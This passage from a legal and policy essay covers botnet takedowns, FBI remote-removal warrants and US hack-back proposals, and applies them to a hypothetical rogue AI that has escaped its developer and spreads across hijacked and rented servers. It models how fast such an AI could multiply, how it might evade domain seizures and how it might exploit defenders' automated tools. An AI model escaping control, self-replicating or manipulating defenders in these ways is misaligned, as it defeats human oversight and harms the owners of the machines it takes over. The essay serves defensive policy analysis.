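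The case against Lumma, a program that steals passwords, had a similar result. Criminals had been selling it since at least 2022. Microsoft sued in Atlanta on May 13, 2025, and obtained a sealed order covering about 2,300 domains, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Microsoft announced the takedown on May 21. The Justice Department seized Lumma's central control panel, while police in Europe and a Japanese cybercrime center pursued its remaining servers, SecurityWeek reported. In July, the security company Trend Micro found that the number of accounts Lumma targeted had returned to about its usual level.

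### A mistaken seizure

Orders without notice can also hurt innocent people, because nobody is in court to correct the company's mistakes. In June 2014 Microsoft seized 22 domains from No-IP, a US company whose customers use its domains to reach their home and office computers. Microsoft argued that No-IP had done too little about criminals among those customers. No-IP disputed this, as TechRadar's *Microsoft seizes 22 No-IP domains in malware crackdown* reported.

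Microsoft meant to filter out only the criminals, but its systems failed to do this, and No-IP said that millions of its customers' addresses stopped working. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later settled the case. Acting against an AI that hides among a host's ordinary customers would carry the same risk of cutting them off, and the risk would be greater if the judge had only an hour to check the list.

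### The cases of 2026

Microsoft now uses AI to prepare these suits. In June 2026 it acted against Amadey, which gives criminals access to computers, and StealC, which steals passwords. Different people wrote the two programs, but both relied on the same infrastructure. Microsoft says AI tools cut some of the analysis that uncovered this shared infrastructure from hours or days to minutes.

This let Microsoft bring a single suit under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a US law against organized crime that can cover everyone involved in a criminal enterprise. Microsoft disrupted more than 200 control servers. By the time of the announcement, it had identified over 18,000 victims' computers and cut them off from the criminals. However, it had linked the two programs to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first half of May alone.

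Other cases targeted the sort of machines that a rogue AI might rent or hijack:

- RedVDS rented cheap virtual computers to criminals. In January 2026 Microsoft sued in Florida and took legal action in Britain for the first time, while German and other European police seized servers, according to Euronews (2026).
- In July, Google and the FBI disrupted NetNut, a service that hid criminals' traffic behind more than 2 million hijacked smart TVs and streaming devices, as The News International's *Google disrupts proxy network used by hackers for malware operations* (2026) reported.
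- In September, Microsoft and Google took down another seller of virtual machines, according to Cawley (2026), in *Microsoft, Google took down $66 million cybercrime marketplace that sold virtual machines*.

RedVDS is the most useful precedent for dealing with a foreign host that ignores complaints. Microsoft could not rely on asking RedVDS to remove abusive customers, because serving them was its business. Microsoft instead acted against the whole service, with help from police who could reach the servers.

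AI developers have also sued people who misuse their models. In December 2024 Microsoft obtained an order to seize the domains of a group that used stolen keys to sell access to Microsoft's AI services. On June 12, 2026, Google sued a Chinese group it calls Outsider Enterprise, alleging that the group's software used Google's Gemini model and other AI tools to build scam websites. Two weeks later a New York judge barred the group from using AI in this way, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*.

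Anonymous criminals abroad will probably ignore such an order, so it is useful mainly because Google can show it to the American companies that serve them. Two weeks is also a long time in this kind of crime. Google said the group had put up 9,000 fake websites in one two-week period, according to a Ukrainian-language report, *Google подав до суду на китайську кіберзлочинну організацію* (Сизов, 2026).

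### Warrants that let the FBI clean a machine

Before December 2016, a federal judge could usually issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district, one of 94 in the country. A change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets one judge authorize remote searches across the country. The judge can do this when hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts, or when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location. Only the government can seek such a warrant, so companies contribute by supplying evidence and technical help.

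The FBI used the rule in 2021. That January and February, hackers exploited unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs companies' email servers. They left web shells, small programs that let them return. On March 2, Microsoft published a report on the attacks, which the FBI cited in its warrant application, as JD Supra's *U.S. Takes Unprecedented Action to Disrupt State-Sponsored Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange* explained.

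Many owners removed the web shells themselves, but hundreds of US servers still had them weeks later. According to Dark Reading's *FBI Operation Remotely Removes Web Shells From Exchange Servers*, an FBI agent told the court that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove them, because the files were hard to find or the victims lacked the skill. The FBI copied the web shells as evidence and deleted them without first asking the owners. The Justice Department announced the operation on April 13, six weeks after Microsoft's report. It warned that owners might still need to fix the underlying flaws and expel the hackers from the rest of their networks.

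A private company played a larger part in removing PlugX, a program that Chinese state-backed hackers used to control other people's computers. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia found a server that controlled infected machines and took over its internet address for $7. Sekoia worked out that it could send a command to make PlugX delete itself, but left the decision to national authorities. By July 2024 French police had control of the infrastructure, according to Courthouse News.

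The FBI tested the command to make sure it did not affect anything else on a computer. According to the Justice Department, the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024 and had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers by the time the last one expired on January 3, 2025. The FBI has since used similar operations against other malware. In November 2026, federal authorities removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers, according to *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026). They blame Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims.

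A hospital that knew what words would make a rogue AI erase its own weights could give them to the FBI, much as Sekoia worked with the French police. With a warrant, the FBI could then send those words to the AI on machines that the hospital could not lawfully reach on its own. Testing would be harder than it was with PlugX, because a model might respond to the same words differently on different machines.

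The rule's provision on damaged computers covers servers that an AI has broken into, but not those it has rented. The FBI could serve an ordinary warrant on the host of a rented server.

### How long each case took

| Case | Time before action | What the operation reached | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, 2010 | Months of investigation, then an order on the day of the suit | 277 domains | No new infections seven months later |
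| TrickBot, 2020 | Years of tracking, then six days from order to announcement | 120 of 128 known servers | Activity rising within days |
| Exchange web shells, 2021 | Six weeks from Microsoft's report to the FBI's announcement | Hundreds of US servers | Owners still had to fix the flaws |
| PlugX, 2023 to 2025 | 11 months from Sekoia's discovery to the first warrant | About 4,258 US computers | No known return of the deleted copies |
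| Lumma, 2025 | Over two years on sale, then eight days from suit to announcement | About 2,300 domains | Near its usual level within about two months |

These cases do not show how fast the courts could work in an emergency, because Microsoft chose when to sue, often waiting so that it could disrupt everything at once, and the FBI wanted to avoid breaking the computers it was cleaning. Still, no one in these cases went from discovering a network to shutting it down within a few days.

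### How fast attackers move

Attackers already work much faster than that. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first hijacked machine to another on the same network. The average for criminal groups was 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025.

Attacks involving AI have been about as fast. Each new copy in Palisade's test took about 54 minutes, and the intruders in the cloud breach that Anthropic reported took full control in roughly three hours. The attack on Hugging Face lasted six days, less time than Microsoft took between filing the Lumma suit and announcing the result.

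None of these figures measures how quickly a rogue AI would multiply on the open internet. Suppose the number of copies doubles every six hours. After a delay of *t* hours, each original copy has become 2^(*t*/6) copies. The table compares this growth with a doubling time of three days, which is closer to what Zhou and Freeman expect on household devices.

| Delay | Where the delay comes from | Copies if doubling takes 6 hours | Copies if doubling takes 3 days |
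|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Longest time for quick removals of new TrickBot servers | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| 2 days | Slower end of a hearing with a court monitor | 256 | 1.6 |
| 8 days | Lumma, from suit to announcement | 4.3 billion | 6 |
| 6 weeks | Exchange, from report to announcement | No meaningful figure | 16,384 |

The AI could not reach 4.3 billion machines, because far fewer could run the model. It would run out of machines to take long before the eight days were over. A six-hour doubling time may also be too pessimistic. It is nearly seven times slower than Palisade's pace for a single copy, but that pace comes from one successful chain under easy conditions.

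Getting the first order quickly is not enough either. If copies double every six hours, defenders would have to remove about half of all running copies every six hours to stop the number from growing. Microsoft and its partners disabled 58 replacement servers in under two weeks, which was impressive against a human gang, but at the assumed pace a single copy of an AI would become 64 in a day and a half.

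Botnets are also easier to disable because their hijacked computers usually depend on a central server for commands, so one court order can cut off hundreds of thousands of machines. A rogue AI with its weights on every machine could keep working after it lost its domain, though its copies might have trouble finding one another. A court order against domains would work better on an AI that ran its model on a few powerful machines and used weaker ones to relay its commands.

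### Could the courts keep up?

The best reply to these figures is that the judge is rarely the slowest part of the process. The court took less than a day in the Waledac case, and federal rules let judges approve warrants by telephone. Lawyers could prepare most of a complaint and a draft order before an emergency, leaving blanks for the addresses. AI tools can shorten the investigation. Hosts can also act quickly once they have the paperwork. During the TrickBot operation, Microsoft and its partners found some new servers, chose a legal method and disabled them in less than three hours. One provider acted less than six minutes after they contacted it.

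Under some orders, the company also doesn't have to file a new suit each time the attackers move to a new domain. Boscovich's team asks the court to appoint a monitor who remains assigned to the case. If Microsoft finds a new domain that meets criteria the court has already approved, it can get a telephone hearing within 24 to 48 hours and then take the domain down. Microsoft's *Digital Crimes Unit* (2021) describes these monitors as standard in its cases against state-backed hackers.

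Necurs was a botnet that generated new domain names by formula. In 2020 Microsoft worked out the formula and blocked more than six million names before the operators could use them, according to its *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. Names that an AI made up without a formula would be harder to predict.

Microsoft can sometimes avoid going to court. When it finds its copyrighted code in malware, it sends US hosts a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Boscovich says this is possible because US courts ruled in *Google v. Oracle* that software interfaces can have copyright protection. But the Supreme Court left that question open in 2021 and decided the case for Google on other grounds, so the theory is less secure than he suggests. A takedown notice would also help only if the rogue AI used code owned by the company sending it.

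With all of this in place, a company might get from discovery to disconnection within a day for machines in the United States. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that investigators find the machines at once. If the number of copies of the AI doubled every three days, it would grow by about a quarter in that day. If it doubled every six hours, there would be 16 times as many copies, many of them on machines the order did not list.

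The law also limits how far companies can prepare. A court needs an actual dispute, so no judge can sign an order against an AI that has not yet harmed anyone.

### An AI with nobody behind it

Both routes assume that a person has broken the law. An AI is not a legal person, so a company cannot sue it and prosecutors cannot charge it. Courts do not appear to have decided what happens if an AI is operating a botnet on its own.

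The lack of a human defendant might not matter at first. A company can sue unknown defendants, and early in an attack it would have good reason to suspect that people were involved. The FBI could argue that it was investigating a probable crime. The difficulty would grow once investigators established that no person was directing the AI, because the company would then want a longer injunction and have no one to name in it.

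The company might sue the AI's developer, but the developer has no authority over the hijacked servers. The company could also ask the judge for an order under the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts give orders to people outside a case when this is necessary to carry out the court's decisions. But the company would need an existing case, because the Act can't be used to start one.

A developer whose weights had leaked might turn to the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. In extraordinary circumstances, it lets a judge order the seizure of property without notice to stop a trade secret from spreading. But the judge must find that the person holding the secret probably took it improperly or conspired to do so, which would cover a thief but not a university whose server the AI had hijacked. Most hosts would presumably disconnect a hijacked server voluntarily, so this limit matters mainly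 when a host is afraid to act without an order or cannot find the server's owner.

### Machines outside the United States

A US court can reach some foreign criminals through American companies. Verisign runs the .com registry from Virginia, so a judge there can take a .com domain away from an owner in any country. The judge has no similar power over a server in Moscow. The order in the TrickBot case covered servers in the United States, and Microsoft dealt with servers elsewhere afterwards, Duo reported. Boscovich concedes that his copyright notices cannot compel foreign companies either.

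The FBI's warrants have the same limit. The Justice Department (2021) asked to search only Exchange servers in the United States. In the PlugX case, Sekoia had seen infected machines around the world contacting its server from at least 90,000 internet addresses a day, so the 4,258 US computers were a small part of the problem. Other countries had to decide for themselves whether to send the command.

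Each member of the Budapest Convention keeps a contact point that other members can reach at any hour, mainly to help preserve evidence and find suspects. Shutting down servers in several countries still takes planning. Police and prosecutors from eight countries worked together on the June 2026 operation that included StealC. They disabled 326 servers and 142 domains in one week, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), but they had agreed on the targets beforehand. A rogue AI could add servers in another country during that planning.

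## Should companies be allowed to go further?

Court orders and FBI warrants may be too slow for an AI that copies itself quickly, which makes letting companies act for themselves more appealing. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several ways to do this, and in August 2026 President Trump ordered a program in which vetted companies may hack foreign criminal groups under government direction. But most of these plans would do little against a rogue AI, because they assume a human attacker. Helping the owners of the machines act sooner would be safer.

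### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, introduced the best-known bill in 2017 and again in 2019. The later version, the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019), would have loosened the CFAA in two ways.

It would have exempted beacons that a thief carries off with stolen files. The beacon could report its location but could not destroy data, impair the essential functions of the attacker's computer or intentionally open a back door.

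The bill would also have given companies a defense against criminal charges for entering an attacker's computer. The victim of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion" could have done so to gather information that would help it identify the attacker, disrupt the continuing attack on its own network, or study the attacker's methods. It would first have had to notify an FBI task force and wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice. It would not have needed the FBI's approval, and the bill set no deadline for the acknowledgment. The defense would have expired after two years.

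Several limits protected other people's machines. A company could not intentionally destroy information that belonged to someone else, or create a threat to public health or safety. On an "intermediary" computer, which the attacker used but did not own or primarily control, the company could do only the reconnaissance needed to trace the attack. Machine owners in the United States could still sue the company.

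Graves wrote in the bill's findings that only "qualified defenders" who were highly confident of the attacker's identity should use these methods. But the operative text offered the defense to any victim of a persistent intrusion. The bill never got past committee (Stener, 2026, *Delegating Hacking Back*). A 2021 Senate bill proposed only a study of the idea.

### Georgia's bill and letters of marque

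Georgia's legislature went further in 2018 by passing SB 315, which would have made unauthorized computer access a state crime but exempted "active defense" measures meant to prevent or detect intrusions. The bill did not define those measures. Google and Microsoft urged Governor Nathan Deal to veto it, warning that companies could abuse the exemption to harm competitors. Deal vetoed it that May, citing national security concerns. Even if he had signed it, companies that hacked back would have risked federal prosecution, because a state cannot create exceptions to the CFAA.

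Other proposals would revive letters of marque, licenses that governments once gave private ships to attack and seize enemy vessels. The Constitution lets Congress grant them, but according to Stener, Congress has not done so for two centuries. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced a bill that would let the president license private parties to seize the people and property of cybercriminal groups outside the United States. Stener doubts that cyber letters of marque would work, because they raise the same worries about skill and foreign policy as Graves's bill and would need quick action from a divided Congress.

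### Contractors under government direction

Stener proposes a regulated industry of "hack-back contractors" instead. Security firms such as CrowdStrike would get government clearances, and victims would hire them. The FBI or the Department of Homeland Security would assign each task, approve it and review it afterwards. If a contractor found that a foreign state was behind an attack, it would have to stop and hand over the case.

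Stener argues that this needs no new law, because contractors could work under the CFAA's exception for law enforcement. Two recent cases offer some support. A Puerto Rico broadcaster accused the satellite company DISH and federal agents of illegally accessing its computers during a piracy investigation. A federal court dismissed the CFAA claim in 2024 because DISH and the agents had acted under search warrants, and an appeals court affirmed in 2025. In the other case, a California court rejected the same defense from the Israeli spyware company NSO Group, which had not shown that the exception applied to it. But the court did not rule out the defense for other private companies.

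These cases show that a company can share the government's exemption when it helps with an authorized search, but not that the government can authorize a search merely by hiring a company. In the DISH case a judge had already issued warrants, and a contractor entering an American's server for the FBI would probably need a warrant too. The exemption also covers state and local police, so a county sheriff might try to recruit hackers. Stener suggests that the Justice Department discourage this by promising stricter enforcement against contractors who work without federal oversight.

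In *Partners or Provocateurs?*, Seymour and Wales (2025) want policymakers to decide what companies are supposed to achieve, what they may do and to whom, and who is liable if a company harms outsiders. They do not endorse a particular plan. One works for a cyber insurer and the other for a security vendor, and both companies have an interest in the answer. Of these questions, liability has given the government the most trouble since.

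### What the US government allows in late 2026

In its national cyber strategy of March 6, 2026, the White House (2026) promised to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, soon denied that this was permission to hack back, telling an audience that he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", CyberScoop reported. WilmerHale concluded in *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) that the law on hacking back had not changed.

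Five months later, the administration did give companies an offensive role. Trump's August 12 memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), created a program run jointly by officials from the Justice Department and Homeland Security. Participating companies may secretly enter the computers of foreign criminal groups to collect information, and may disrupt or destroy the groups' systems.

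The conditions are strict:

- The program's directors must review each operation and approve it in writing.
- The directors cannot approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.
- If a company finds that it has unintentionally targeted an American or a computer in the United States, it must stop and report this immediately.
- The government may require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

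The memorandum did not change the CFAA, and a president could not change it alone. The memorandum requires the program to comply with that law and treats the companies' work as part of lawful federal operations, much as Stener proposes. A hospital that hacks back on its own initiative has no more legal protection than before. Headlines such as Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) can obscure this. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) notes that CNN called the participants "cyber privateers". Privateers, however, held their own licenses and kept much of what they captured.

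The program's operating procedures were due by October 11. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on October 15 that the administration had not settled how to pay companies or protect them legally. WilmerHale warned in March that the innocent owner of a machine could sue a contractor under state law. Federal agencies generally cannot promise to cover unlimited losses that Congress has not funded.

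Japan gave similar powers to the state. Under a law its parliament passed in May 2025, the police, and in the most serious cases the military, may enter and disable servers used in attacks, including servers abroad. They normally need approval from an independent commission, but in an emergency they can act first and report afterwards. Operators of essential infrastructure have to report attacks, and the government shares threat information with them, but the law does not let companies hack back. Japan's approach makes it clear who is responsible for a mistake, but the response can be only as fast as the government's specialists.

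### The arguments over hacking back

Supporters of hacking back point out that the police cannot keep up. In 2024 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress that even if the FBI assigned all its cyber staff to China, Chinese state-backed hackers would outnumber them by at least 50 to 1. One of the findings in Graves's bill was that the Justice Department had prosecuted only 165 computer fraud cases in 2017.

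These numbers show a shortage of investigators, which the government could also address by hiring more or using contractors. They do not show that an ordinary victim would do the job well. Prosecutions are also a poor measure, because many hackers live in countries that will not extradite them.

A better argument is that companies often see attacks first. Nikita Shah and Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, write in their paper *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that some companies have intelligence abilities close to a state's. Companies also own much of the infrastructure that attackers use. When thieves are copying a company's files, a delay of a few hours can give the thieves time to finish.

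The 2015 act lets a company cut off the transfer of stolen files on its own network, but Congress has refused to authorize following them onto someone else's computer. By the time the files get there, the thief may have made other copies. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, is therefore only partly right when it complains that in forty years Congress has never legislated whether a victim may interrupt such a theft.

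Opponents worry most that a company will hit the wrong target, such as another victim whose hijacked computer is relaying the attack. Supporters reply that a company can interrupt an attack without knowing who is behind it. Graves also meant to make tracing easier by allowing limited reconnaissance on intermediary machines. But if the company goes on to disable one of those machines, any mistake could harm its owner.

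Hacking back could also provoke a foreign government. Rob Joyce, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, feared that even a narrow law would leave "unqualified actors bringing risk to themselves, their targets, and their governments". Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, thought hacking back could, at worst, start a war. Government supervision partly addresses this concern, since officials know more than a company about how another state might react.

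But supervision creates a diplomatic problem. Stanford CIS, a technology law center, pointed out that the FBI reviews in Graves's bill could make the United States responsible under international law for private hacking. The risk is greater in Trump's program, where companies act on the government's behalf.

CSIS also fears that separating criminals from state-backed hackers could take months. The memorandum's wording makes such a delay less likely, but at the risk of a more dangerous mistake. It excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, and officials must assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The government could therefore approve an operation quickly and learn later that it had attacked another state's hackers.

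Critics also call hacking back vigilantism, because the victim decides who is guilty and what to do about it. Graves told the New Yorker that he wanted only "a neighborhood watch". But a neighborhood watch reports suspects to the police, and his bill would have let victims enter a suspect's computer themselves.

Contractors under government direction avoid most of this objection, but they lose some of the speed that makes hacking back attractive. A company acting alone can respond in minutes, without anyone checking that it has the right machine. Having officials review every target makes mistakes less likely but may take days or longer. Every proposal involves this tradeoff, though good preparation could shorten the review.

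Even with legal protection, many companies might not want to go further. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how a listed company would justify the risk to its board. The law firm Steptoe warns that participants could face more attacks, and CSIS reports that companies fear for their employees' safety if they are asked to take on drug cartels.

### If the attacker is a rogue AI

None of these proposals covers an AI running without human direction, so applying them to one takes some inference. This table applies them to an AI on two of the machines from the earlier example, an engineering firm's hijacked server in the United States and a server at a foreign host that ignores complaints.

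| Proposal | Engineering firm's server | Foreign host's server |
|---|---|---|
| Graves's bill | Probably reconnaissance only | Entry to gather information, but no deletion of other people's data |
| Schweikert's bill | No, because it covers seizures abroad | Doubtful, because it concerns criminals and their property |
| Stener's contractors | Probably only with a warrant or the firm's consent | Possible under federal direction |
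| Trump's program | Not without any further authorization the law requires | Only if a foreign criminal group is behind the AI |

Graves's bill would have helped less than its reputation suggests. A hospital could not have used it to delete the AI's weights, because the weights do not belong to the hospital. A developer would have had a better argument for deleting its own stolen weights, if it was also the victim of a persistent intrusion. The bill also defined an attacker as "a person or an entity", which may not include an AI.

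Trump's program has a similar gap because it targets foreign groups that commit cybercrime. An AI that escaped from an American developer and works for nobody is neither clearly foreign nor clearly a group.

The deterrence argument also changes when the attacker is an AI. Stener lists deterrence among the benefits claimed for hacking back, since it makes crime riskier and more expensive. But an AI can't be sent to prison. It might avoid companies that fight back, but it might also respond to the threat of deletion by making more copies sooner.

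The strongest reason to loosen the law is that delay does more harm if the AI is multiplying. But a single successful strike would gain little time. If companies removed 90% of the copies, the rest would need about 3.3 doublings to restore the original number. That would take ten days if the copies doubled every three days, and only 20 hours if they doubled every six hours. To keep the number down, companies would have to enter other people's machines repeatedly, risking damage each time.

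With a rogue AI, identifying who is behind the attack matters less, because a defender only needs to know that the AI is running on a particular machine. But the risk to innocent owners is greater. A criminal may own some of the computers used in an attack, while an AI cannot legally own anything, so every machine it uses belongs to someone else, such as a firm it has hacked or a hosting company it is paying.

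People could not check machines one by one fast enough to keep up with the fastest spread, so companies would be tempted to automate the response. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that autonomous tools in Trump's program could outpace human oversight and exceed their approved limits. Even a very accurate tool could do a lot of harm. Suppose the AI is on 1,000 of a million servers, and the tool flags 99% of the infected servers but also one in 1,000 of the others. It would shut down 990 infected servers and 999 uninfected ones.

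A rogue AI could exploit such tools by attacking one hospital through another's server to get the first hospital to disable the second.

The best case for an exception is an emergency in which lives are at risk, the owner cannot be reached and no official can act in time. Congress could let a company disconnect the machine running the AI, forbid it to delete anything, and require it to report to the FBI at once and pay for any damage. Even this exception would be hard to use, because disconnecting a stranger's server from outside usually requires breaking in, and few hospitals could do that during an attack. The government might hire the firms that could do it, even without an exception.

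### Narrower remedies

Congress could instead make it easier for people who already control the machines to act. The most direct way would be to extend section 1505 to defensive measures, so that courts would dismiss suits over them as they do for monitoring and sharing. In 2021 the Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts from industry, government and nonprofits, recommended something close to this. Stener notes that the group wanted service providers to be able to block malicious traffic in good faith without fear of liability.

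Such protection would help a small host that hesitates to shut down a paying customer. But it would also take away a reason to be careful, and an injured patient might have no one to sue. Congress could limit the protection to blocking traffic and disconnecting machines, which are easy to undo, and keep liability for gross negligence. Under that rule, CrowdStrike would still have to answer Delta's claim of gross negligence over the 2024 outage.

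Emergency consent would let companies help owners who lack the skill to remove an AI from their machines. An email would probably satisfy the act's requirement of written consent, and owners could name someone in advance who is authorized to send one at any hour. Congress could also accept spoken consent that the owner confirms in writing the next day. It could also let the defensive measure protect either the company or the owner, as the House bill of 2015 would have done.

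Treating an owner's silence as consent would be a mistake. Many small firms have nobody on duty at night, so a company could wait an hour and then hack almost any of them.

Faster court orders would help when a host wants legal cover or refuses to cooperate, and courts could keep a judge on call for emergencies. Congress could also let a company sue over a harmful program that has no known operator. Trademark law already has a similar rule, which lets a trademark owner sue a domain name itself when the owner cannot find the person who registered it. The new law could let the judge add machines to the order as investigators find them. Each machine's owner would need a quick way to object, because a list compiled in a hurry will contain errors.

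A legal deadline for cloud companies to act could save more time than any of these, since hosts now have no general deadline for answering a victim's complaint. The European Union already requires online platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an order from a national authority. Congress could set a similar deadline for isolating a server that a federal agency has identified as running a rogue AI. The order should come from an agency because an AI could send thousands of false complaints. Small hosts would struggle to keep staff available around the clock, and they would reasonably expect protection from their customers' lawsuits in return.

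These changes would work best on American machines. They would not make a foreign host act if it ignores complaints, so the United States would still need help from the host's government or a supervised operation. Trump could widen his program to cover AI systems with no known operator. The CFAA's exception covers "protective" work, which arguably does not require a criminal suspect, but officials would still need lawful authority for the operation itself. They would also have to decide whether stopping one copy was worth the risk of another country treating the operation as an attack.
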